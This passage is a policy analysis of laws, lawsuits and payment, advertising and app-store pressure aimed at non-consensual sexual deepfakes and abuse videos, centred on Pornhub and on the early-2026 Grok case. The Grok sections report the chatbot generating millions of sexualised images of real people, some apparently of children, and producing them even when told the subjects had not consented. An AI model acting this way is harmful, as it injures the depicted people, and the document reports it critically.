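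American experience with sexual content is closer to the problem of deepfakes. After Congress exposed platforms to some sex-trafficking lawsuits in 2018, several removed legal sexual material along with illegal material. Critics said this pushed sex workers towards more dangerous ways of finding clients, such as working on the street. Spier and Van Loo respond that the law could make a platform liable only after a person in a video has notified it. Such a rule would have covered the women who wrote to Pornhub, and a platform could follow it without deleting every sexual video it hosts. It wouldn't help a woman who doesn't know that a video of her exists.

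## Legal duties to depicted people and the Grok case

Congress had already created a duty of this kind in the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, which requires platforms to remove an intimate image once the person in it complains. Laws in Britain and the European Union also require platforms to look for such dangers without waiting for a complaint. In 2026 the EU and Minnesota banned *nudification tools*, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a sexualised or nude one.

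All of these laws are relevant to the Grok case. At the start of 2026, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a very large number of sexualised pictures on the social network X, many of them showing real people.

### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can report a platform that ignores a request or offers no way to make one.

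According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, a removal request needs only a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. The depicted person can authorise someone else to file it. That would have answered one of Meta's objections in the Oversight Board's Instagram case, where a friend reported the video. But that video seems to fall outside the Act, which covers nudity and sexual acts, because the woman was wearing a dress.

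The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, though Orrick says it is unclear which efforts count as reasonable. A second fake based on the same photograph isn't an identical copy, so the depicted person would have to find it and complain again.

Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. On the second day of enforcement, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It said only that the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images on their sites. A company could fix that by adding a request form and responding to requests, while continuing to make the images. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law. By mid-June, federal prosecutors in New York had also announced two arrests under the Act.

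### False reports and lawful pictures

Daphne Keller's objection to Germany's 24-hour deadline applies here too. Suppose a moderator is 99% sure that a request is false. Refusing it still carries a 1% chance of breaking the law, and 1% of the maximum penalty is about $531. Even if the FTC pursued only one violation in a thousand, the expected cost would be 53 cents, which is more than most posts earn. Removing the picture costs the platform almost nothing, since the Act protects good-faith removals from lawsuits. A company that cares only about money will therefore remove almost anything people report.

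People can exploit this removal process because requesters have to sign but don't have to prove who they are, and the person who posted the picture has no right to reply before it is removed. Someone with a grudge could pose as an adult performer and get her lawful videos removed, which would cost her income. YouTube's open copyright form already attracts false claims, so some people will surely file false removal requests too.

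Supporters of a short deadline can reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture does less harm than leaving up a fake nude, because the platform can restore the picture later but can't undo the harm once a woman's colleagues have seen the fake. They can add that the Act covers a narrow kind of content. A moderator can see at once whether a photograph shows a naked person, while two days may not be enough to judge whether an article libels a mayor. The Act is therefore of little use for suppressing articles, or cartoons in which everyone is dressed.

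The first reply is a good defence of the 48-hour deadline. The second works less well for lawful pornography, because the decision to remove it depends on consent, which a moderator can't see. But Congress could deal with that without extending the deadline, by letting the poster contest a removal and by punishing deliberate lies.

### Whom a victim can sue

The Take It Down Act does not provide compensation for victims. If a woman seeks damages from the company whose software made the picture, Section 230, the law that protected Pornhub, may block her claim. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, but it does not protect a website for information that it helped to create.

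For an ordinary upload, the division between user and site is fairly clear, because the user made the video and the site hosted it. With an image generator, the user supplies a photograph and a request, and the company's model makes the new picture. The company can argue that the user is the author, just as someone who alters a photograph with editing software is responsible for the result and the software's maker isn't. The opposing argument is that the model made the picture. This argument looks stronger for a fake nude, because the model added the harmful part of the picture, which the user didn't have.

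Courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their AI systems generate. Justice Neil Gorsuch assumed during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that it doesn't protect what an AI system writes, but remarks at a hearing aren't binding. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a federal judge threw out X's claim that Section 230 overrides a state ban on some election deepfakes. That law punishes people who share deepfakes, so the ruling did not decide who counts as the author of a generated picture.

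The DEFIANCE bill would give victims of sexually explicit deepfakes a clearer right to sue. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), they could sue anyone who knowingly made the deepfake, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it in order to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim hadn't consented, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Labelling the picture as fake would be no defence. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the picture was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or they could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue and could ask to do so under a pseudonym.

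These terms cover the buyer as well as the maker. A man who paid a few dollars for a sexual deepfake could owe $150,000, though he might well have too little money to pay it. The bill would help less against the company behind the software, which could deny knowing about the particular picture.

The Senate passed DEFIANCE on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives had not voted on it by late November. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns. The group usually campaigns against internet censorship, but it supports this bill because it considers the wording specific enough to avoid restricting other speech. A right to sue the person responsible also gives platforms less reason to delete lawful pictures than a removal deadline with a penalty does.

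### Looking for risks in advance

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm connected with gender-based violence, so the duty covers harm to depicted people even if they have never opened an account. Platforms must report on their risks every year. They must also send the European Commission a separate report before launching a feature that critically affects those risks, as the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains.

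The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, but cases are slow. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now reply before any final decision. The Act also lets users of a service claim compensation for losses caused by a breach. A depicted person who has never used X may not qualify, even though the Act requires X to consider her.

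Britain's Online Safety Act applies to any service where users share content with each other. Since March 2025, these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to stop people from encountering the worst kinds (including intimate image abuse), and remove any illegal content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

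Ofcom (2026) said in February that the British Act generally doesn't cover an image a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or other users can see it. If it is pornographic, the only duty is to check users' ages, which protects children who might see the image but not the woman in it. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate illegal images that people made with the separate Grok app, even though a person who asked for one might be committing a crime. Since 6 February 2026, it has been illegal to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

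Foreign companies can also avoid much of the Act's enforcement. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop working with a site, or to make internet providers block it, but only while the site is breaking the rules. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, describes what happens when a site blocks British visitors after Ofcom fines it. Blocking those visitors ends the breach, so Ofcom can't get an order just because the fine is unpaid, and it is hard to collect the fine from a company with no British assets.

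### Banning the tool

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers more than websites that advertise nudification. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company breaks the ban if its tool is meant to make such material, or if it could reasonably foresee that people would be able to get such results repeatedly and had no reasonable and adequate safety measures to prevent them. The second test resembles negligence, and how it applies will depend largely on what regulators accept as adequate. A business or person using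 someone else's system breaks the ban only by using it to make this material.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of the new rules' first day. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The one site that had apparently gone was under Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to test any law fairly, but the Estonian example suggests that a ban works best on companies within a regulator's reach.

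Minnesota's ban took effect earlier, on 1 August 2026, after legislators approved it by 197 votes to 1. The state can seek $500,000 each time someone accesses, downloads or uses a tool in violation of the law. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that the law also covers pictures made with consent, and could apply even when someone edits a photograph of herself. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but opposed the final one because it thinks the law fails to balance free speech with remedies for victims.

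xAI sued to block the law five days before it took effect. In its reply to xAI's first request, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that the company had effectively conceded that the law has many constitutional uses, and hadn't shown that the unconstitutional ones outweigh them. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He reasoned that a company facing urgent harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. As MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes, he has not decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

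The EU requires consent instead of banning the pictures outright, which avoids Masnick's objection about people who edit their own photographs. But companies then have to find out whether the person in a photograph agreed, which almost nobody has managed to do. Many companies will probably find it cheaper to refuse all realistic nudes of identifiable people, which would bring them close to Minnesota's rule.

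These laws and the DEFIANCE bill ask different things of a depicted person.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Before or after the harm | Who has to complain | Does it pay the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | A valid removal request | After | The depicted person or her representative | No |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Running a very large platform | Before | Nobody | Possibly, if she uses the platform |
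| Online Safety Act (UK) | Running a service where users share content | Before, with removal afterwards | Nobody | No |
| Nudification ban (EU) | Offering the tool without adequate safeguards | Before | Nobody | No |
| DEFIANCE bill (US, not yet law) | Making, sharing or obtaining the deepfake | After | The depicted person, in court | Yes, if the defendant has the money |

(Victims may have separate claims for damages under national or state law.)

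### What Grok produced

In late 2025, people could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and the results appeared publicly on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures that showed children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. Musk joined in and promoted the trend, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

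The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X in that time, counted the sexualised ones and scaled up the result.

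About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and the sample was large enough that the sampling error in the 3 million figure is only about 1%. The figure for children rests on about 100 images, so its sampling error could be as much as a fifth in either direction. The Center's method of counting matters more than either margin, because it included people in underwear or swimwear and didn't examine the requests or the original photographs. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people, or people who asked for the picture themselves. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, which is probably too strong for a count that includes swimwear.

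A second study, by the research group AI Forensics, looked at 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Both studies found that more than half of the images Grok made for people on X were of this kind. They used different definitions and partly different dates, so the gap between 53% and 65% means little.

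No complaint system could have kept up with the images. At the Center's estimated rate, Grok would have produced about 545,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act gives a platform to remove one. Many of the pictures would also have fallen outside the Act and the EU ban, which cover nudity and sexual acts, because a picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither.

### Restrictions and tests

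X first responded on 9 January by limiting Grok's image feature on the site to paying subscribers. The limit probably reduced the number of pictures, and payment details make a user easier to trace. But it didn't require the consent of the person in a photograph, and X now earned subscription money from everyone who could still request such pictures. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "an insult" for Grok to allow them for anyone willing to pay.

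Musk then said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal because its principle was to obey the laws of each country or state. By 15 January, X had announced it had stopped Grok from altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the change reportedly covered public requests to Grok on X, but not the separate Grok assistant on the same site, and relied partly on blocking by location. Such a block depends on the user's location, which may differ from where the person in the picture lives.

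The restrictions had gaps from the start. That same morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear. *Guardian* reporters uploaded pictures of clothed women to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, and got back short videos of the women undressing, which was more than they had asked for, according to LBC. Reuters journalists also obtained sexualised pictures after X's announcements. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) mentions a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced such pictures even when users told it outright that the people depicted had not consented.

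These tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed, though they can't show how often. The last result is the strongest evidence because nobody had to guess whether there was consent.

Minnesota may have had more success. xAI told the court that it would have "no practical choice" but to restrict image editing when the law took effect, because the penalty was $500,000 per image with no exception for companies that take precautions. Two days after the law took effect, Masnick had seen no announcement of any change. But Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. One company's response in one state is weak evidence, and xAI had an interest in making the law look burdensome. Still, the response fits the theory of liability in the previous section, since even a small chance of paying $500,000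 outweighs anything a company could earn from a single picture.

### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, and Ofcom had not issued the provisional findings required before any fine. It had found that accounts that hadn't proved their age could access some pornography on X, a problem it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately. That fix, which protects viewers, is the clearest improvement Ofcom credits to its investigation. Ofcom then set aside the child-safety part of the case to concentrate on illegal content, which includes the fake intimate images. Britain's privacy regulator is separately investigating whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully.

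The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December. If preliminary findings take as long as they did in the Meta case, they will come in the summer of 2028, though a single case is a poor basis for predicting the timing.

Vergnolle's study of X's risk reports shows that the duty to assess risks in advance had achieved little. None of X's three annual reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built Grok into the site. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", but concluded that it was managing the risk and classified the spread of such material as low risk.

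Vergnolle thinks the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones. The reports partly support her, because a regulator that had read them promptly could have asked, months before the pictures appeared, why Grok was missing. But the company writes its own assessment, and a fourth report could have mentioned Grok and rated that risk low as well. The new ban leaves less room for such a judgment, because xAI can hardly claim after January that it couldn't foresee such pictures. The EU's AI Office will also enforce the ban directly against AI systems that are part of very large platforms, so a case about Grok on X would not depend on a small national regulator.

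### The lawsuits

Only the lawsuits could bring the depicted people money. In California, a group of women are suing xAI over Grok deepfakes that show them in sexual situations, and they hope to represent others in a class action. In July 2026 a judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A woman who had to sue under her own name would reveal to anyone reading the court record that the pictures exist. In late September, a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

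Another proposed class action, against xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and the image-generator company Stability AI, concerns sexually explicit images of the plaintiffs as children. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that more plaintiffs joined in July. In a third suit, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok produce such material and then uses the results to train Grok further. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial.

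xAI has also sued one of its own users over images made with Grok. If the courts accept that users are the real authors of these pictures, Section 230 may protect the company, and the women will have to look for their money from people like him.

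## Pressure from payment companies, advertisers and app stores

Lawsuits and investigations take years, but a company that a platform depends on can act in days. A site that sells subscriptions needs card payments, a free site needs advertisers, and a phone app needs a place in Apple's or Google's store.

The video site in the earlier examples earned 640 and refused to pay for a consent check that would have cut its profit by about 39. Suppose its payment company now threatens to leave unless the site adopts the check, and the site would earn nothing without card payments. The site will adopt the check if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that the payment company will carry out the threat. But if the site could switch to another payment company for 30, it would switch instead.

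Payment companies have their own reasons to threaten to leave a platform. Victims may sue them, newspapers may name them, and card networks have rules that banks and merchants must follow. They also often have little to lose by leaving. Suppose a card company keeps 1% of the 10,000 that customers spend on a site. It earns 100, so a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit that costs 20,000, an expected loss of 200, is enough to make it leave, even if nearly everything on the site is lawful. A platform that fears liability may delete some lawful posts, but a card company can only accept or refuse the whole site.

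The depicted person pays neither the card company nor the platform, so her distress matters to the card company only if it might lead to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. Advertisers represent her no better. In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Madio and Quinn (2025) model a site funded by advertising and find that it will probably remove too little unsafe content when advertisers and users have similar preferences about that content, and too much when their preferences conflict.

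### Pornhub in December 2020

On 4 December 2020 the *New York Times* published a column about abuse videos on Pornhub. Users posted 6.8 million videos a year, according to an extract in Boing Boing (2020). The column said most of them probably showed consenting adults, but many showed child abuse or non-consensual violence. Visitors could download the videos, so copies survived even after Pornhub removed the originals.

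Pornhub quickly banned downloads and said that only verified users could upload. SiliconANGLE's *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos* (2020) reports that Visa and Mastercard cut ties with the site soon afterwards. Pornhub then took down the videos that unverified users had already posted. The number of videos on the site fell from 13.5 million on a Sunday night to 2.9 million by the following afternoon, according to BuzzFeed News. All this took ten days, whereas women in the GirlsDoPorn videos had complained to the company without success.

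The column and the card companies' decisions came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. The best evidence about the company's motives comes from a case that the FTC and Utah brought in September 2025 against Pornhub's owner, Aylo (called MindGeek in 2020). Three FTC commissioners, Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025), summarised the allegations in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, saying that the company audited its sites only after Visa and Mastercard threatened to leave and impose huge fines. The audit allegedly found tens of thousands of videos and photographs showing child abuse or people who hadn't consented.

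The company allegedly suspended offending channels to avoid fines, then restored most of them once the threat had passed. One audit found 35 channels hosting and advertising illegal material, and the company banned five of them. Thousands of illegal videos allegedly remained even after it removed more than 10 million videos. Before that purge, moderators reviewed a video only after more than 15 users had flagged it, so a woman could not get a video of herself reviewed just by flagging it. This left more than 700,000 flagged videos unchecked.

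Aylo settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has tested these claims. 404 Media's *Pornhub Will Pay $5 Million Over Allegations of Hosting Child Sexual Abuse* also notes that it's unclear from the complaint whether some of the videos with violent titles showed consenting adults role-playing. But restoring the channels is what we'd expect from a company trying to avoid fines rather than prevent harm.

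### Mastercard's consent rules

In April 2021 Mastercard announced new rules for every site that sells adult content through its network. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, lists the main requirements:

- documented consent, and proof of age and identity for everyone shown and everyone who uploads
- a review of all content before publication
- a response within seven business days to complaints about illegal or non-consensual content
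- a way for anyone depicted to ask for removal

Mastercard's rules took effect on 15 October 2021, according to the Age Verification Providers Association. They went further than the Take It Down Act did four years later, because they required sites to have evidence of consent before publishing anything, whether or not anyone complained. However, Mastercard relied on the banks that connect merchants to its network to certify that each site had effective controls.

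Until 2024, Pornhub did not require proof of consent from every person shown, 404 Media reports. Mastercard had less influence over the site by then because it had already stopped processing payments there and could no longer threaten to do so, though it could offer to resume.

Mastercard's withdrawal had been only partial, because advertisers could still use its cards to pay Pornhub's advertising business, TrafficJunky, until August 2022. Mastercard and Visa both suspended payments to TrafficJunky within a week of a federal judge's ruling that Visa had to face a lawsuit over a sexual video on Pornhub, brought by a woman who was 13 when someone filmed her in it (Los Angeles Times, *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child*, 2022). Mastercard (2022) said it had first learned of the advertising revenue from the ruling. Visa's chief executive disagreed with the ruling but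 said it had created "new uncertainty", according to The Washington Times (2022). The video was already publicly known, so the timing is good evidence that the risk of liability led the companies to act.

That risk has since fallen and risen again. In September 2025 a different judge dismissed all the claims against Visa. Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, attributes the dismissal to Visa's passive commercial role. Payments Dive reports that on 9 July 2026 the same judge allowed claims under federal trafficking law and California's unfair-competition law to go ahead, but dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim. According to the Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026), the plaintiffs had strengthened their allegation that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment despite knowing about the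 illegal videos. If they win on that basis, card companies will have a reason to apply their rules to their largest customers too.

The FTC settlement legally requires Aylo to do much of what Mastercard had asked for. Aylo must check that everyone in a user's video is an adult who consented, and remove the video if one of them later withdraws consent. The Utah Attorney General says Aylo must also undergo independent audits every two years for ten years. Aylo paid Utah $5 million and will owe another $10 million if a court finds that it hasn't complied. Aylo says all the substantive requirements were already in place or on the way.

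### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai stopped allowing bounties for real people's likenesses in August 2024, but users could still share models that imitated real people. It banned those models too in May 2025. 404 Media described the ban as the latest of several changes that followed pressure from payment processors and 404 Media's own reporting. It expected the ban to make non-consensual pornography significantly harder to produce, at least for a time. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from payment companies was not the only reason for the ban.

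The ban applied to likenesses of real people but not to models of invented ones. This came close to the narrow consent limit discussed earlier, although it also stopped people from sharing models of themselves. Civitai couldn't recall files people had already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can keep making pictures on their own computer. By July 2025 users had also uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. The ban probably made a model of a particular actress harder to find, which may have put off casual users, but a determined user could still find one.

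### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, publicly urged payment companies to stop serving game shops that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, adopted a rule against content that breaks the standards of payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed some adult games. Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including games that had nothing to do with rape or incest. It later made free ones visible again.

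In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites. It said it allows all lawful purchases but requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard hadn't contacted it directly, but that payment processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game and had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand.

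Both accounts could be true. A card network can write a broad rule and leave banks and processors to apply it, and each has a reason to apply it more strictly than the one before. The developer then loses her sales, and every company involved can say that another made the decision.

Unlike Pornhub's videos, most of these games showed invented characters, so removing them did not protect any depicted person. Campaigners argue that games about rape encourage contempt for women in general. That would also harm people who neither buy nor play the games, but the claim is much more disputed, and it can't justify hiding a game about two consenting adults.

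### Whether the harm moves elsewhere

*Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) examines where visitors went after Pornhub's removals. It compares daily visits to 48 adult sites in eight countries with visits to other kinds of websites before and after December 2020. Pornhub's large rivals made no similar cuts to their libraries.

| | Change in visits | Change in visits per day |
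|---|---|---|
| Pornhub and its sister sites, after one month | −41% | −25 to −28 million |
| Large rivals, over six months | +10% | +27 to +43 million |
| Small fringe sites, over six months | +55% | +6 to +7 million |

(The percentages come from the working paper and the daily numbers from earlier slides, so they may not match exactly.)

The fringe sites, which are often malicious and full of pirated videos, grew fastest, but they started small, and most of the extra visits went to the large rivals. Together the other sites gained more visits than Pornhub lost, so displacement probably wasn't the only cause of their growth. Most of the missing videos were probably lawful, so the fall in Pornhub's visits doesn't show that 41% of its audience wanted abuse.

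Visits are a rough guide to harm. Suppose that 100 visits to the old Pornhub did 100 units of harm to depicted people, and that the removals cut the harm per visit from 1 unit to 0.2. If 41 of those visits move to other sites, the 59 that remain do about 12 units of harm. If 33 of the 41 go to large rivals that are as bad as Pornhub used to be, they do 33 units. The other eight go to fringe sites. Total harm rises above 100 units only if a visit to a fringe site does more than about seven times as much harm as a visit to the old Pornhub. Displacement therefore probably cancelled part of the benefit, but it would have cancelled all of it only if the fringe sites were that harmful. Women whose videos had already spread to fringe sites gained the least.

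Madio and colleagues conclude that the outside pressure was justified because the rivals had no incentive to clean up on their own. They add that the pressure had an indirect benefit, since one rival, XNXX, gained so many visitors that the EU designated it a very large platform in 2024. This brought it under the stricter duties of the Digital Services Act.

Another study suggests that fewer people than feared switch sites when access to one becomes difficult. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown and Davis, 2026) examines 25 American states where age-verification laws led Pornhub and other prominent sites to restrict access. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on top adult sites, 50 were already on sites that never restricted access, 30 continued through software that hides a user's location, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law, and 10 disappeared. These people could get around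 a local block by hiding their location, but visitors to Pornhub in 2020 couldn't recover the removed videos that way.

Pressure from advertisers has a weaker record. In 2016 the European Commission persuaded parts of the advertising industry to agree on principles for keeping money away from piracy sites, and a firmer agreement followed in 2018. *Follow the Money* (Batikas, Claussen and Peukert, 2019) tracked 392 piracy sites for three years by recording which outside services their pages contacted. On average, the number of sites using EU advertising services did not change significantly, but the number using the most popular EU services fell by 42%. The study found no reaction from services outside the EU and no fall in visits to piracy sites.

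A piracy site that loses one advertising service can use one of many others, like the video site that can switch payment companies, but Pornhub couldn't easily replace Visa and Mastercard. This difference suggests that voluntary agreements work mainly on large, well-known companies, which have the most to lose from bad publicity.

### Advertisers, app stores and Grok

Advertisers had been spending less on X for years before Grok filled it with sexualised pictures in January 2026. X said nearly all of its top 100 advertisers had come back, but Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’* cites an estimate that those brands spent about half as much in 2025 as in 2022. Those cuts gave X little reason to restrict Grok, because they came before the pictures and advertisers had not offered to reverse them if X acted.

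Isba, a British trade body for advertisers, called the pictures "extremely concerning" but left each company to decide where to advertise, according to The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* (2026). Acting together had become risky after Elon Musk sued an advertisers' federation and several brands in 2024, accusing them of an illegal boycott of X. The FTC later let two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on the condition that they not coordinate to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. That condition concerns political views, not sexual deepfakes, and any brand can still leave X by itself. But losing one brand's budget matters little to X, and advertisers now find it about as hard to organise as a platform's scattered victims do.

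Apple had a stronger position, since it could remove Grok and X from every iPhone user's app store. In January, three senators urged Apple and Google to remove both apps, in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden's office published. Apple privately told the senators it had found both apps violated its guidelines, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and warned that it might remove Grok. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a second version.

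The threat evidently got xAI to change its app, though regulators were pressing the company at the same time. But reporters kept obtaining sexualised pictures after xAI announced its restrictions. Because Apple kept its findings private, nobody outside could check what it had asked for or whether xAI had done it. Sherman (2026) complains in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Grok was still in both stores in early December.

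Both stores also earn money from such apps. In January, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress women in photographs. It put the apps' combined revenue at $117 million, of which the stores take a cut. Sherman, who campaigns against the apps for the feminist group UltraViolet, cites a later figure of $3.9 billion. That figure includes apps such as Grok, which people also pay for to do other things, so it is a poor measure of what the stores earn from nudification.

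The app stores have mostly acted when someone pointed to particular apps. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026). *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple then removed several. In October Apple explicitly banned nudification apps disguised as ordinary photo editors, which its rules already prohibited in general terms. In November *Wired* found that people could make deepfakes with more than 400 apps in the two stores.

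BeSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. Of these, 109 could produce non-consensual nudes, although they were advertised as harmless fun. Apple and Google therefore can't find such apps by reading descriptions alone, but they can test the apps themselves, since a few academics were able to.

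### Rules without an appeal

Sex workers and civil-liberties groups object that payment companies have become unelected censors. The ACLU's *How Mastercard is Endangering Sex Workers* argues that Mastercard's requirements are so vague that platforms remove lawful material to be safe, often with inadequate automated tools. It says performers have lost income while going through repeated and sometimes impossible identity checks.

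Those checks can also endanger some of the depicted people they are meant to protect. The *Mastercard Impact Report* from the Free Speech Coalition, an adult industry trade group, explains that each platform must now hold performers' consent forms and identity documents, which producers used to keep. The FTC alleged that Aylo's staff emailed unencrypted copies of passports and driving licences to colleagues who shouldn't have seen them. Performers who work under stage names have good reason to fear this kind of exposure.

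Mastercard's 2021 announcement gives depicted people a way to request removal but mentions no appeal for a performer whose lawful video a site has refused. Unlike a court, a card company doesn't have to hear her side before banning her work, and she may never learn which rule she broke.

Supporters can reply that these companies acted before the government did. Visa and Mastercard left Pornhub more than four years before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, and Mastercard announced its consent rules more than four years before the FTC brought its case against Aylo. For a woman whose video was online in 2020, waiting for a fair procedure would have meant that people kept watching it for years.

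That is a strong defence of the pressure on Pornhub, where the demand was for evidence that real people had consented. It is much weaker for itch.io, which hid lawful games because it feared losing payments, and where no law was coming to replace the pressure. Mastercard could keep its consent requirement while publishing exactly what it forbids, giving reasons for each refusal and letting an independent reviewer hear appeals. Legislators would probably have to require these changes, because neither independent game developers nor depicted people bring Mastercard enough business to give it a commercial reason to make them.
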